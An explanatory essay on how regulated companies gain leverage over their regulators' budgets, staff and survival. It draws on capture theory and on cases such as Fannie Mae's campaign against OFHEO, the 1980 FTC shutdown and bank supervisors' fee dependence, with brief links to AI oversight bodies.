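# How regulated companies gain control over their regulators' budgets, staff and survival, and what this means for AI oversight

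## What a regulator depends on and how regulated companies can reach it

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature creates to carry out policy in one area, such as banking, aviation or medicines. According to vLex's *Regulatory Agencies*, these agencies employ specialists, write rules that fill the gaps in general laws, and settle individual disputes. The modern American version dates from 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads.

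Regulation costs companies money and sometimes shields them from competitors, so they have long tried to influence it. When their influence turns regulation away from the public's interest and towards the industry's, scholars call it regulatory capture. Most of their work concerns agencies' decisions. But a regulated party (a company, its executives or its trade association) can also gain power over what an agency needs to make decisions, such as its budget, its staff or its continued existence. The bodies that governments have recently set up to oversee artificial intelligence need these things as much as railroad commissions did.

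### The five dependencies

An agency that inspects coal mines depends on others for almost everything it needs to do its work. It needs legal authority to enter a mine and shut it down. It needs money for salaries, travel and laboratory tests, and staff who can find the faults in a ventilation plan. It needs a leader in post who is willing to sign a closure order. It also needs information, much of which, such as daily gas readings, is held by the mine's operator.

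In the United States, a regulator's legal authority comes from Congress, which creates the agency and lists its powers by statute. Congress can later amend the statute, move the powers elsewhere or abolish the agency. A president cannot repeal a law but can veto Congress's attempt to change or repeal it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a 2026 case, expected that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from agencies that the president controls.

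Regulators usually get their money through an appropriation, a sum that Congress grants, generally for one year. Congress may attach a rider, a condition that forbids the agency to spend the money on a named activity, so a law can go unenforced without being repealed. Congress does not decide much of federal spending each year. *Congressional Budget Reform*, a law journal article of the 1970s, gives an estimate of 75.1 percent for the "relatively uncontrollable" share of the budget in fiscal year 1974, which included interest on the debt and payments on old contracts. Congress normally does decide a regulator's payroll each year. Some agencies avoid the annual vote by charging the industry. An assessment is a compulsory charge on regulated companies that pays for their regulator, and a user fee pays for a particular service, such as reviewing an application. Either one weakens Congress's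 control over the agency and may give the companies that pay it more influence.

Most agency employees belong to the civil service, which hires on merit and keeps its staff when a new president takes office. Congress began this system with the Pendleton Act of 1883. Managers can dismiss a tenured employee for misconduct or poor work, cut whole groups of jobs through a formal layoff procedure called a reduction in force, or leave vacancies open. An agency with too few experts may delegate, letting a company's own employees do inspections or approvals on its behalf, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with Boeing.

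The president nominates the leaders of regulatory agencies and the Senate confirms them. Some agencies have a single head and others a board whose members serve fixed terms. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect board members from dismissal except for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Single directors lost this protection in a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and on June 29, 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will, and that the ruling may also affect job protections for ordinary civil servants. The Court exempted the Federal Reserve because of its history, and Michigan Public's *Supreme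 Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that a 5–4 majority let one of its governors, Lisa Cook, stay in her job while the lower courts hear her case.

A vacancy on a regulator's board can matter as much as a dismissal, because some boards cannot act without a quorum, a minimum number of members. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums as a way for Congress to restrain a president, since the Senate could stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. A quorum requirement would also help anyone else who wanted the agency idle.

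Information is the only thing a regulator depends on that companies control from the start. New technology creates a separate problem, because it can make the agency's purpose unclear. In *The Regulatory Process*, the Princeton political scientist Marver Bernstein wrote that when a technology is unstable, changing fast and little tested, the line between regulating an industry and promoting it may blur or vanish.

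### Three accounts of capture

Bernstein's theory that commissions pass through a life cycle, set out in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), dominated discussion of regulatory failure for a generation. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, summarise the cycle as a process of ageing in which the agency grows rigid, loses general political support and comes under the industry's control. The mechanism is electoral. A mass movement, such as farmers angry at railroad rates, pushes Congress to create a commission, which regulates strictly for a while. Then the movement fades, and the industry is the only group still rewarding politicians who take an interest in the commission.

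Bernstein and others relied on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railroad president "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter records only what an interested observer expected to happen. It is not evidence that the commission complied.

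Some agencies recover from capture, and *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) tries to explain why. In its model, an industry dominates an agency as long as nobody else votes on the issue, and the agency turns back towards the public once a mass group makes the issue matter at elections again. Weingast tested the model on agency budgets in five areas of regulation, from consumer products to nuclear power. He reasoned that protecting a scattered public costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so the budget Congress grants should show whom it wants the agency to serve. His model did better than its rivals in four areas, and none of the models explained the Food and Drug Administration's budget. Weingast called the results preliminary. If his reasoning is right, a legislature can change whom an agency protects by changing its budget, without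 amending its statute.

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, had meanwhile dropped the idea of decline. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry wants from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

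His main test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly ran long hauls that trucks could not compete for, and where the roads were good. All three patterns appeared, although the effect of roads was weak for six-wheel trucks. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

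Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have identified him with it ever since. A later critic in the online magazine ProMarket listed five core weaknesses in the article, with overclaiming first. The weakness that matters most here is in Stigler's method. He held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". But every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

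To close that gap, Carpenter and Moss define capture as the process or result by which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. To measure the public interest, Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

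Few cases meet this standard. The two editors think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find industry intent hard to prove. They accept that their test may miss some real capture, but think wrongly finding capture is the more common error. That trade-off seems right for claims about an agency's budget or staff, because many people outside the industry also have reasons to want a smaller agency.

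Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, also treat capture as a matter of degree. They call it strong when a regulation's benefits (*B*), minus its costs (*K*) and the loss that capture causes (*C*), fall below the smallest net benefit that would justify keeping the regulation (*η*), and weak otherwise. If *η* is zero, a regulation with benefits of 100 and costs of 60 can lose up to 40 to capture before the public would be better off without it. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

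Deregulation, which Stigler and many after him recommended as a remedy for capture, makes little sense when the industry's aim was less regulation, because abolishing the agency would give the industry what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss call this pattern corrosive capture and believe it is now more common than the kind Stigler described. For the worst cases, they propose replacing the regulator, as France did with its medicines agency after a drug scandal.

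### Power over the agency's means

A mining company can ask its regulator for a weaker dust limit. The change goes through a public procedure, and a miners' union can challenge it in court. Even if the company succeeds, the agency keeps its inspectors and may tighten the limit again in a few years. The company could instead persuade legislators to cut the inspectors' travel budget. No rule then changes, so the union has no decision to challenge. The cut benefits every mine, including those whose owners never asked for it, and weakens the agency on matters the company had not considered.

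Companies have several ways to affect the budget, staff and survival of the agencies that regulate them. The mortgage company Fannie Mae had a regulator whose budget came up for a vote every year. Carpenter and Moss note that banks can choose the legal form that puts them under the least rigorous supervisor. Electric utilities have an interest in who sits on the state commissions that set their rates. Elon Musk, whose companies answer to several federal agencies, helped lead a government effort to cut agencies' staff and spending. This power may also affect regulators even if no company uses it. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down for fear of political or legal retaliation.

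*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) is the fullest account of how to weaken an agency through its staff, money and reputation, and it is about presidents. It distinguishes substantive deregulation, which repeals or softens particular rules, from structural deregulation, which leaves the rules alone and weakens the agency that applies them. A president can leave posts empty, put temporary officials in charge, ignore the agency's experts, move its money elsewhere, overload its staff with busywork or damage its reputation. Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan did some of this, and Donald Trump's first administration did it more aggressively and with more coordination.

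Three American laws ought to prevent a president from depleting an agency: the civil-service law, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which governs temporary appointments, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed to stop presidents from withholding money it had granted. Freeman and Jacobs find that presidents can get around all three. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act, helps little because it exempts matters of "agency management or personnel" from its rulemaking requirements and courts generally do not apply it to the president. The next president can reverse a policy fairly easily, but rebuilding a depleted agency takes time away from governing. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that only Congress can stop a determined president.

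### Hostility, capture and proof

A hostile administration is an elected executive that wants an agency weakened, redirected or closed, whether for good reasons or bad. The agency may duplicate another or cost more than the harm it prevents, and voters may have elected a president who promised to regulate less. Congress, which created the agency, may also abolish it. Freeman and Jacobs leave ordinary swings in policy and enforcement priorities out of their definition. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to count as capture when it comes through elected channels than when a regulator starts it on its own, without voters' approval in repeated elections.

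That presumption has limits. Legislators can also be captured, and Carpenter and Moss's definition covers them. A president who leaves a statute in place but starves the agency that must carry it out of resources has a weaker claim to a mandate than a Congress that repeals the statute. Freeman and Jacobs think such a campaign arguably breaches the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully. But a breach of that duty is capture only if a regulated party helped bring it about.

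Four questions therefore have to be answered about any particular case:

1. Who gained power over the agency?
2. Through which of the five dependencies?
3. What changed in the regulator's behaviour?
4. Did the regulated party cause the change, or merely benefit from it?

A smaller budget is not enough to answer the third question, because an agency may lose money and keep inspecting at the same rate, or keep its money and stop bringing cases. Most accusations fail on the fourth question. Historians long blamed incumbent broadcasters for the US radio regulator's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no improper pressure in the record, and found that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Christopher Carrigan found that the push to favour industry at the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator,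 came partly from voters and their elected representatives. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affected enforcement at the real mine safety agency, beyond the effect of the industry's influence. Moss and Carpenter discuss these studies alongside Nolan McCarty's model of complex industries, which shows how honest regulators can end up favouring companies because they need the companies' knowledge.

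The hardest case to classify is one in which the company does nothing to influence the regulator. Suppose the head of the mine agency drops a prosecution because the company has friends on the committee that approves the agency's budget. The miners are in as much danger as if the company had asked for this, but because it didn't ask, this is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition.

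## Annual budgets set by Congress: Fannie Mae, the Federal Trade Commission and a medical research agency

Congress divides its yearly spending decisions among appropriations subcommittees, each a small group of members that writes the budget for a set of agencies. A company that wants a weaker regulator therefore has to persuade only a few people. Its lobbyists talk to the subcommittee's members and staff as they draft the bill, and sometimes supply the wording.

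The subcommittee can oblige in several ways. It can cut the sum the agency asked for, or earmark part of the budget for a named purpose, leaving less for everything else. It can withhold money until something happens, such as the arrival of a new director, or add a rider against a particular rule or investigation. It can also put a complaint in the report that accompanies the bill. The complaint has no legal force, but an agency that needs money again next year will read it carefully. House and Senate negotiators then drop many of these provisions when they settle their differences in a conference committee. If one survives, the agency loses the capacity to do the disputed work or gives it up to protect the rest of its budget, though sometimes the agency gives the work up because of the threat alone.

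Congress can harm a regulator without any lobbying by passing its budget late. The agency then runs on stopgap funding, which generally continues the previous year's budget. In January 2004, Armando Falcon, who ran the agency that supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told a House subcommittee that stopgap funding was preventing him from hiring examiners and accountants (Government Executive, *Home financing oversight agency warns of effects of budget delays*, 2004). He needed them because Freddie Mac had just had an accounting scandal and he was now examining Fannie Mae.

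### Fannie Mae and its regulator

Fannie Mae is a shareholder-owned company with a charter from Congress. It raises money for home loans by buying mortgages and guaranteeing securities made from them. In 1992 Congress created Falcon's agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), inside the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to make sure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stayed financially sound. The two companies paid all of OFHEO's costs, but before 2008 the U.S. Code's *Funding* section on the agency let its director collect their money only "to the extent provided in appropriation Acts". So Congress decided each year how much OFHEO could spend, and any cut reduced the companies' bill.

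Fannie Mae worked to keep OFHEO's budget subject to annual appropriations by Congress. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) quotes a January 2000 memo in which William Maloni asked the chief executive, Franklin Raines, for help with "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process". OFHEO concluded that management wanted the agency to be so short of money that it would have to rely on the company for information and expertise. Fannie Mae's lawyers routinely told OFHEO that it lacked authority for whatever it proposed, objected when it hired outside consultants, and tried to draw other agencies into disputes with it.

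Fannie Mae's management had accounting adjustments to hide. In 1998 falling interest rates produced an unexpected cost of $440 million, enough to wipe out senior executives' bonuses. The company recorded $240 million of it, brought forward a tax-credit adjustment planned for 1999, and made up the rest from a reserve. Earnings came to exactly $3.23 a share, the figure that triggered the maximum bonus. OFHEO found similar adjustments year after year, and estimated in 2006 that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. Raines received more than $90 million from 1998 through 2003, with more than $52 million of it tied directly to earnings targets.

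After Falcon opened the special examination in 2003, Fannie Mae's lobbyists responded through the budget process, starting with an earmark. The Bush administration had requested an extra $7.5 million for OFHEO's investigations, and the Senate agreed, but its bill reserved 60 percent of the agency's budget for licensed auditors and audit support. OFHEO's spokeswoman told National Mortgage News that the restriction served no purpose and could harm supervision. OFHEO later found that the lobbyists had helped word the provision and had discussed the percentage at length with congressional staff.

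OFHEO easily met the rule that it spend most of its money on supervision. Falcon put the real share at 84 percent, according to National Mortgage News. The rule was still useful to Fannie Mae because it supplied a reason to investigate the regulator. In June 2004 HUD's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, opened an inquiry into whether OFHEO had complied, and eventually found that it had.

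By then the inspector general had received another request, from Senator Kit Bond, a Missouri Republican who chaired the subcommittee that wrote HUD's budget. Bond asked whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information about Fannie Mae. On Fannie Mae's computers, OFHEO's examiners found a draft nearly identical to Bond's letter, dated almost two weeks earlier. Duane Duncan, the company's chief lobbyist, admitted under oath that Fannie Mae had generated the request. He also testified that the company's top executives expected the inspector general's report to discredit the examination. When the report appeared on a congressional website for one hour, Fannie Mae obtained a copy and passed it to analysts and congressional staff.

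Senator Kit Bond's press release *HUD IG Report Exposes OFHEO Attempt to Overstate Fannie Mae Problems* (2004) quoted damaging material from the report. OFHEO's own chief examiner called Falcon's insistence on sending a critical letter to Raines "unethical behavior" and thought that press timing was driving it. But the inspector general concluded that Falcon had acted within his authority, and a US attorney declined to prosecute anyone over the alleged leak, as National Mortgage News' *Did OFHEO Seek to Embarrass Fannie* reported. The $10.6 billion estimate later vindicated OFHEO on the accounting, but it did not resolve the staff's complaint about how their director used the press.

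The last attempt was the most direct. OFHEO published its first findings on September 17, 2004. That month the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $51.21 million for the agency, which Inside Mortgage Finance's *Senate Bill Could Force Administration’s Hand on Nomination of OFHEO Director* (2004) described as an effort to make the White House replace Falcon. The bill withheld $10 million, about a fifth of the total, until a new director took office. Falcon's five-year term was ending, but he could stay until someone succeeded him, so the agency would have gone without that money for as long as he remained. OFHEO found that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had repeatedly discussed getting this language into the bill.

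The conference committee replaced the condition with a non-binding appeal to the president to remove Falcon and his deputy. According to National Mortgage News' *Dump OFHEO Officials, Lawmakers Urge*, the same bill gave OFHEO $59.2 million, about 50% more than the year before. The White House had requested that increase. In December the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed with OFHEO that Fannie Mae's accounting broke the rules and told the company to restate its results, and Raines left. On May 23, 2006, Fannie Mae agreed to pay a $400 million penalty to settle with both agencies, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

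### Did the lobbying work?

The main account of the campaign against OFHEO is OFHEO's own, but it rests on Fannie Mae's files and its lobbyist's sworn testimony, and few allegations of industry influence have evidence this good. The evidence leaves little doubt that Fannie Mae intended to influence its regulator and acted on that intent. There is less evidence that regulation changed, since the examination continued, its findings were published, and the agency ended the fight with more money. By the test that Carpenter and Moss propose, the campaign of 2003 and 2004 was an attempt at capture that failed.

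The years before 2003 may be the better example. OFHEO described the 1992 law, which weakened its powers and put it into the annual budget process, as a key political victory for Fannie Mae, and said the law helped both companies expand their mortgage holdings unimpeded. For ten years the small agency missed, or could not prove, accounting that had been improper since at least 1998. A better-funded agency might have caught it, but nobody can show how much of the funding shortage Fannie Mae caused.

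When a House subcommittee cut an earlier budget request by 17 percent to $22 million, Falcon blamed the "political maneuverings" of the two companies, according to American Banker's *In Brief*. Both denied lobbying for the cut, and the committee's spokeswoman called the accusation outrageous. Falcon withdrew it two days after the cut, saying he believed the subcommittee had acted "solely on policy grounds". He may have been wrong the first time, but he also had to ask the same people for money the following year, so his retraction is poor evidence either way.

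Bond's office told CFO, a finance magazine, that the senator had only ever wanted a strong regulator and that OFHEO had been ineffective. Both claims are compatible with the lobbying. A legislator may welcome a letter that a company has drafted because he already agrees with it, in which case the company has provided work and timing more than persuasion. The record does not show whether Bond would have asked for the inquiry without Fannie Mae.

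### What the 2008 reform changed

Fannie Mae had also been resisting a stronger regulator more publicly. In 2003 and 2004 it spent $87 million on advertising aimed mostly at Congress, more than a fifth of what all companies and groups spent on such advertising. The Los Angeles Times article *Fannie Spent $87 Million on Ad Campaign* describes a University of Pennsylvania study that concluded the advertisements helped stall a bill for a tougher agency. In June 2006, two years before Congress acted, Senator Jack Reed said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on OFHEO's findings that the regulator needed "the funding, authority, and independence" to keep the companies sound.

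The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of July 30, 2008, replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The old law allowed the director to collect assessments within limits set by appropriations. The new one requires the director to collect enough to cover the agency's reasonable costs, without that limit. Under the U.S. Code, the assessments are not government money, and the White House budget office cannot ration them over the year. FHFA may keep a working capital fund, and it can immediately bill a troubled company for the added cost of supervising it. Congress's accounting office still audits the agency every year, but a subcommittee that dislikes an examination can no longer respond by withholding the agency's annual funding.

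That closes the route Fannie Mae's lobbyists used in 2004. It may not make the regulator harder to influence, partly because a regulator funded by assessments depends on the companies that pay them. The housing case provides almost no evidence either way, because FHFA took control of both companies as their conservator on September 7, 2008, less than six weeks after the law passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GSE Regulatory Reform*. Since then the agency has been running the companies it regulates.

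### The Federal Trade Commission, 1980

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices across most of the economy, publicly got into worse trouble with Congress than OFHEO did. In the late 1970s it agreed to consider banning all television advertising during programmes for children under eight, and advertising for the most sugary products during programmes for children under twelve. The Washington Post called this a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into "a great national nanny".

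Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, had expected the politics to protect him because he doubted that politicians would side with sellers of sweets against children. In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) described how one industry after another went to Congress. Funeral directors objected to a rule that would make them list their prices, and used-car dealers objected to one about disclosing defects. Lobbyists asked friends on the House Appropriations Committee to deny funding for the children's advertising inquiry. He said that virtually every major FTC action that had alarmed an industry led at least one committee or chamber to vote to stop it. Some of these votes led to laws, and in other cases the Commission backed down before Congress had finished.

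Business groups had found what the law journal article *The FTC in the 1980's* calls the agency's Achilles' heel, its three-year authorization. An authorization is a law that sets out what an agency may do and how much Congress may later appropriate for it. By the spring of 1980 the FTC had gone three years without a new one, and some House members refused to release its funds until President Jimmy Carter signed an authorization that curbed its powers.

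In earlier disputes of this kind, agencies whose money ran out had kept working until Congress funded them. But on April 25, 1980, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti ruled that this was illegal. The FTC's money ran out five days later, and it became the first federal agency to shut down for lack of an appropriation, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025). Almost all of its 1,600 employees had to stop work, and the agency cancelled hearings and a major court appearance. Congress passed the authorization and emergency funding within a day.

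Carter signed the FTC Improvements Act on May 28. It restricted the agency's work on children's advertising, funerals, insurance and product standards, and it let Congress veto any FTC rule by a vote of both houses. In his signing statement, *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, Carter (1980) praised the act's requirement for economic analysis and listed the veto among its "less satisfactory" parts.

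In this case the FTC did change course, as the industries had clearly asked, but they were not the only cause. A liberal newspaper had ridiculed the advertising proposal, and Pertschuk conceded that some of the Commission's proposed rules had been too broad. The Senate committee that oversaw the FTC had also lost much of its liberal majority to death, retirement and elections, and Weingast's model would predict roughly this change of course after such a shift. The shutdown resulted more from Civiletti's timing than from lobbying.

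The FTC's defeat also best illustrates why legislators should control budgets. The commissioners who were considering a ban on a whole class of advertising were unelected. Pertschuk admitted that he had run the FTC as though it really were independent and had not bothered to pay his respects to the House subcommittee that funded it. If a president vetoes a change to an agency's statute, the agency keeps its powers, but if there is no agreement on its annual appropriation, it has no money. That gives a legislative majority real bargaining power over officials whom voters cannot remove.

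It gives the same power to anyone who can influence the majority, and this matters more when the bargaining is private. Voters could read the FTC Improvements Act and vote against the people who passed it, but they could not have known that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had helped to settle on the 60 percent in OFHEO's budget. People outside the company and Congress learned of it only because OFHEO had the legal power to search Fannie Mae's files, whereas most agencies never get to read the correspondence about their own appropriations.

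### The back-pain guideline

Congress set up the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989 to fund studies of which medical treatments work. It regulated no one, and doctors were free to ignore the guidelines it sponsored. In December 1994 it published a guideline advising that most patients with acute low back pain recover without surgery. Spine surgeons attacked the guideline and the agency, and in 1995 the agency came close to losing all its funding. It survived with a budget cut of about a quarter, then stopped issuing guidelines. Instead, it paid for reviews of the evidence and left other organisations to make recommendations based on them.

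The surgeons got the change they wanted, but how much they caused it is uncertain. Republicans had just won the House and were looking for programmes to abolish, and many of them associated this agency with President Bill Clinton's failed health plan. The surgeons gave them a reason to choose it and doctors willing to argue against it. The surgeons also do not fit the usual definition of capture, since they were not subject to the agency's rules. The guideline threatened their income because insurers and patients might believe it.

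Congress renamed the agency the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 1999, and it outlasted the quarrel by a quarter of a century. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy, as part of a reorganisation that also cut thousands of jobs. The executive branch made that decision, not an appropriations subcommittee.

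## Fees paid by the regulated companies: bank supervisors and drug review

Companies that pay for their regulator, as Fannie Mae now does, often gain little power over it by paying. This is the case when the law requires them to pay, a formula sets the amount, and no other agency can regulate them instead. A company gains power when it can switch regulators and take its fee with it, especially if the fee is a large share of the agency's income. Many American banks can switch. Companies also gain power when they negotiate what their fees will fund, as drug companies do with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every five years, although they cannot switch regulators.

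### Banks that can change supervisors

An American bank's charter, a licence from a state or the federal government, determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. State banking departments and a federal agency share supervision of state banks. Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, savings banks that put most of their money into home mortgages. Banks can change charters, and some of the largest have. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, note that JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor switched their lead bank from a national charter to a state one and back.

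The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, points out that the OCC can charge only national banks, so it loses the whole fee when one leaves. *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, an American Banker opinion column from early in Joe Biden's presidency, put fees at more than 95 percent of the OCC's $1.1 billion in revenue. Other federal banking agencies lose less when a bank changes supervisor. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) collects premiums from every bank, whoever supervises it, and the Federal Reserve earns most of its income from loans and securities. The column quotes a 2017 warning by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that regulators who fear losing firms "may feel pressured to promote legislation or make decisions that favor regulated firms".

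State banks generally pay less for supervision, but national banks are exempt from some state laws. During the subprime mortgage boom of the early 2000s, the OCC let national banks avoid state laws against predatory lending, which gave banks a reason to take a national charter. John D. Hawke Jr., who then ran the OCC, told the Wall Street Journal in 2002 that losing market share was a concern. He said of the power to override state law, "I'm not the least bit ashamed to promote it".

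The column attributes the OCC's later efforts to attract financial technology firms, under appointees of both parties, to the same motive. That may be right, but agencies that don't charge fees also like to expand their jurisdiction, and a comptroller could sincerely believe that one national rule is better than fifty state rules. It is also hard to say who held the power, because the OCC was competing for banks in general and no particular bank had to ask for anything.

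### Washington Mutual's share of its regulator's income

With a single large payer, a simple calculation shows how much a strict decision might cost the agency:

expected income lost = payer's share of income × added chance that it leaves

The added chance is the increase in the probability of departure that the strict decision causes, beyond whatever chance there was already.

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a $300 billion thrift, was the sixth-largest American bank when it failed in September 2008. It paid 12 to 15 percent of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), more than any other bank, according to a Senate staff report described in InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. Suppose an order to stop making risky loans had made WaMu 10 percentage points more likely to leave for another regulator. The OTS's expected loss would have been 1.2 to 1.5 percent of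 its budget. With a 50-point increase, it would have been 6 to 7.5 percent. A thrift that paid a thousandth of the budget could never have cost the agency more than that by leaving.

Those probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real one. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) reports that charter switches were rare both before and after the OTS closed. Thrifts may have had little wish to leave, or the OTS may seldom have given them a reason to. The formula also shows why paying a large share of a regulator's budget doesn't give a company leverage if it can't leave. The Federal Housing Finance Agency collects its assessments from very few companies, but Fannie Mae cannot pick another housing regulator. New York's assessments on AI developers will also come from very few companies.

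The calculation leaves out what the agency saves when a bank leaves. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) compared the OCC's fee schedule with the hours Federal Reserve examiners spent on different kinds of banks. The OCC says its fees reflect the estimated cost of supervision, and they rose with a bank's size and risk in much the same way as the Federal Reserve's hours did. If an agency's fees matched its costs, it would lose nothing in the long run when a bank left, because it could employ fewer examiners. In the short run, it would have to keep paying examiners it no longer needed or lay them off, and few agency heads want to do either.

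It also leaves out failure, which ends a bank's payments just as departure does. When WaMu collapsed, the OTS lost all of the income that a softer approach might have been protecting. But the OTS would not have paid the depositors. That money would have come from the federal Deposit Insurance Fund, which the FDIC ran. Agarwal and colleagues note that WaMu's failure would have exhausted the fund if JPMorgan Chase had not agreed to take over the bank's assets. The FDIC therefore had a strong reason to want early action against WaMu, while the OTS collected the fees.

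Documents in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Hearing 111-672, Volume 2* show that the OTS repeatedly identified faults in WaMu's lending. According to the staff report, the OTS saw major problems from 2002 onwards but relied on the bank to fix them voluntarily and never forced a change. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, said the OTS had overseen WaMu "on a collaborative basis, not a regulatory basis". American Banker's *Pitiful OTS Blamed for Wamu's Fall* reported that he also accused the agency of acting forcefully only to block the FDIC.

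This makes the fee a plausible motive, but the OTS had others. *The Second S&L Scandal*, by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, describes an agency that cut its staff by 25 percent between 2001 and 2004 and asked lenders to evaluate their own compliance with consumer protection law. John Reich, who became the agency's director in 2005, cautioned regulators against interfering with thrifts that had shown they could manage risky loans. WaMu's share of the budget cannot easily explain such a general policy. Evidence that the OTS treated small thrifts more harshly for the same kind of lending would strengthen the case that the fee influenced it. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) lacks that comparison because it presents WaMu as a case history.

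### Studies of supervisors' leniency

Comparing strict and lenient supervisors is difficult because banks choose between them. A lenient agency may make its banks riskier, or risky banks may seek it out. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Riegle Act of 1994, under which state and federal examiners take turns at the same state-chartered bank every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on the bank's condition, so any consistent gap between the two sets of ratings comes from the examiners. Banks eligible for the rotation made up about 80 percent of American commercial banks but held only 38 percent of the assets.

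Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating, a score for a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. Bank failures were more common in states whose examiners were most lenient relative to federal examiners, and more banks there could not repay their bailout money after the 2008 crisis.

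State banking departments rely largely on bank fees for funding, whereas the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, which carried out the federal examinations, don't depend on examination fees. The results therefore look like evidence against fees, and the researchers at first read them partly that way. The abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, attributed some of the differences to "regulatory capture by industry constituents". *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary on Agarwal's website, linked this to the state departments' reliance on fees.

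By April 2013 the researchers had a different explanation. State examiners were more lenient where the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they tested. Some states also lacked enough money and trained staff. The researchers found no support for corruption as a cause, including the "revolving door" through which officials take jobs in the industry. A state examiner may therefore be lenient with a bank because a crackdown would hurt local borrowers, or because the department cannot afford enough examiners. The fixed rotation isolates the effect of having a state examiner instead of a federal one, but the two differ in more ways than who pays them.

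Before the Riegle Act, federal and state supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period. When they began to alternate, supervision became significantly more lenient. The stricter supervisor lost some control over the bank because a more lenient one came next.

Carpenter and Moss recommend replacing the regulator in the worst cases of capture, and Granja and Leuz studied what happened when a lenient regulator was replaced. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS, and in July 2011 the OCC and the FDIC took over supervision of its thrifts, which made up about a tenth of American deposit-taking institutions. Other banks in the same counties kept their old supervisors, so Granja and Leuz could separate the effects of the change from those of local economic conditions.

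The new supervisors were stricter. Former OTS thrifts became more likely to recognise losses on their loans, and their formal agreements with supervisors more often required them to improve their risk systems or check the qualifications of senior managers. More directors and executives left. The thrifts also made about 10 percent more small-business loans than before, relative to other banks in the same county and year, without taking more risk. The increase came from thrifts with above-average capital, while the weaker ones cut such lending. The cost of the new systems offset the extra revenue, so returns on assets did not improve, which may be why the thrifts had not made these changes on their own.

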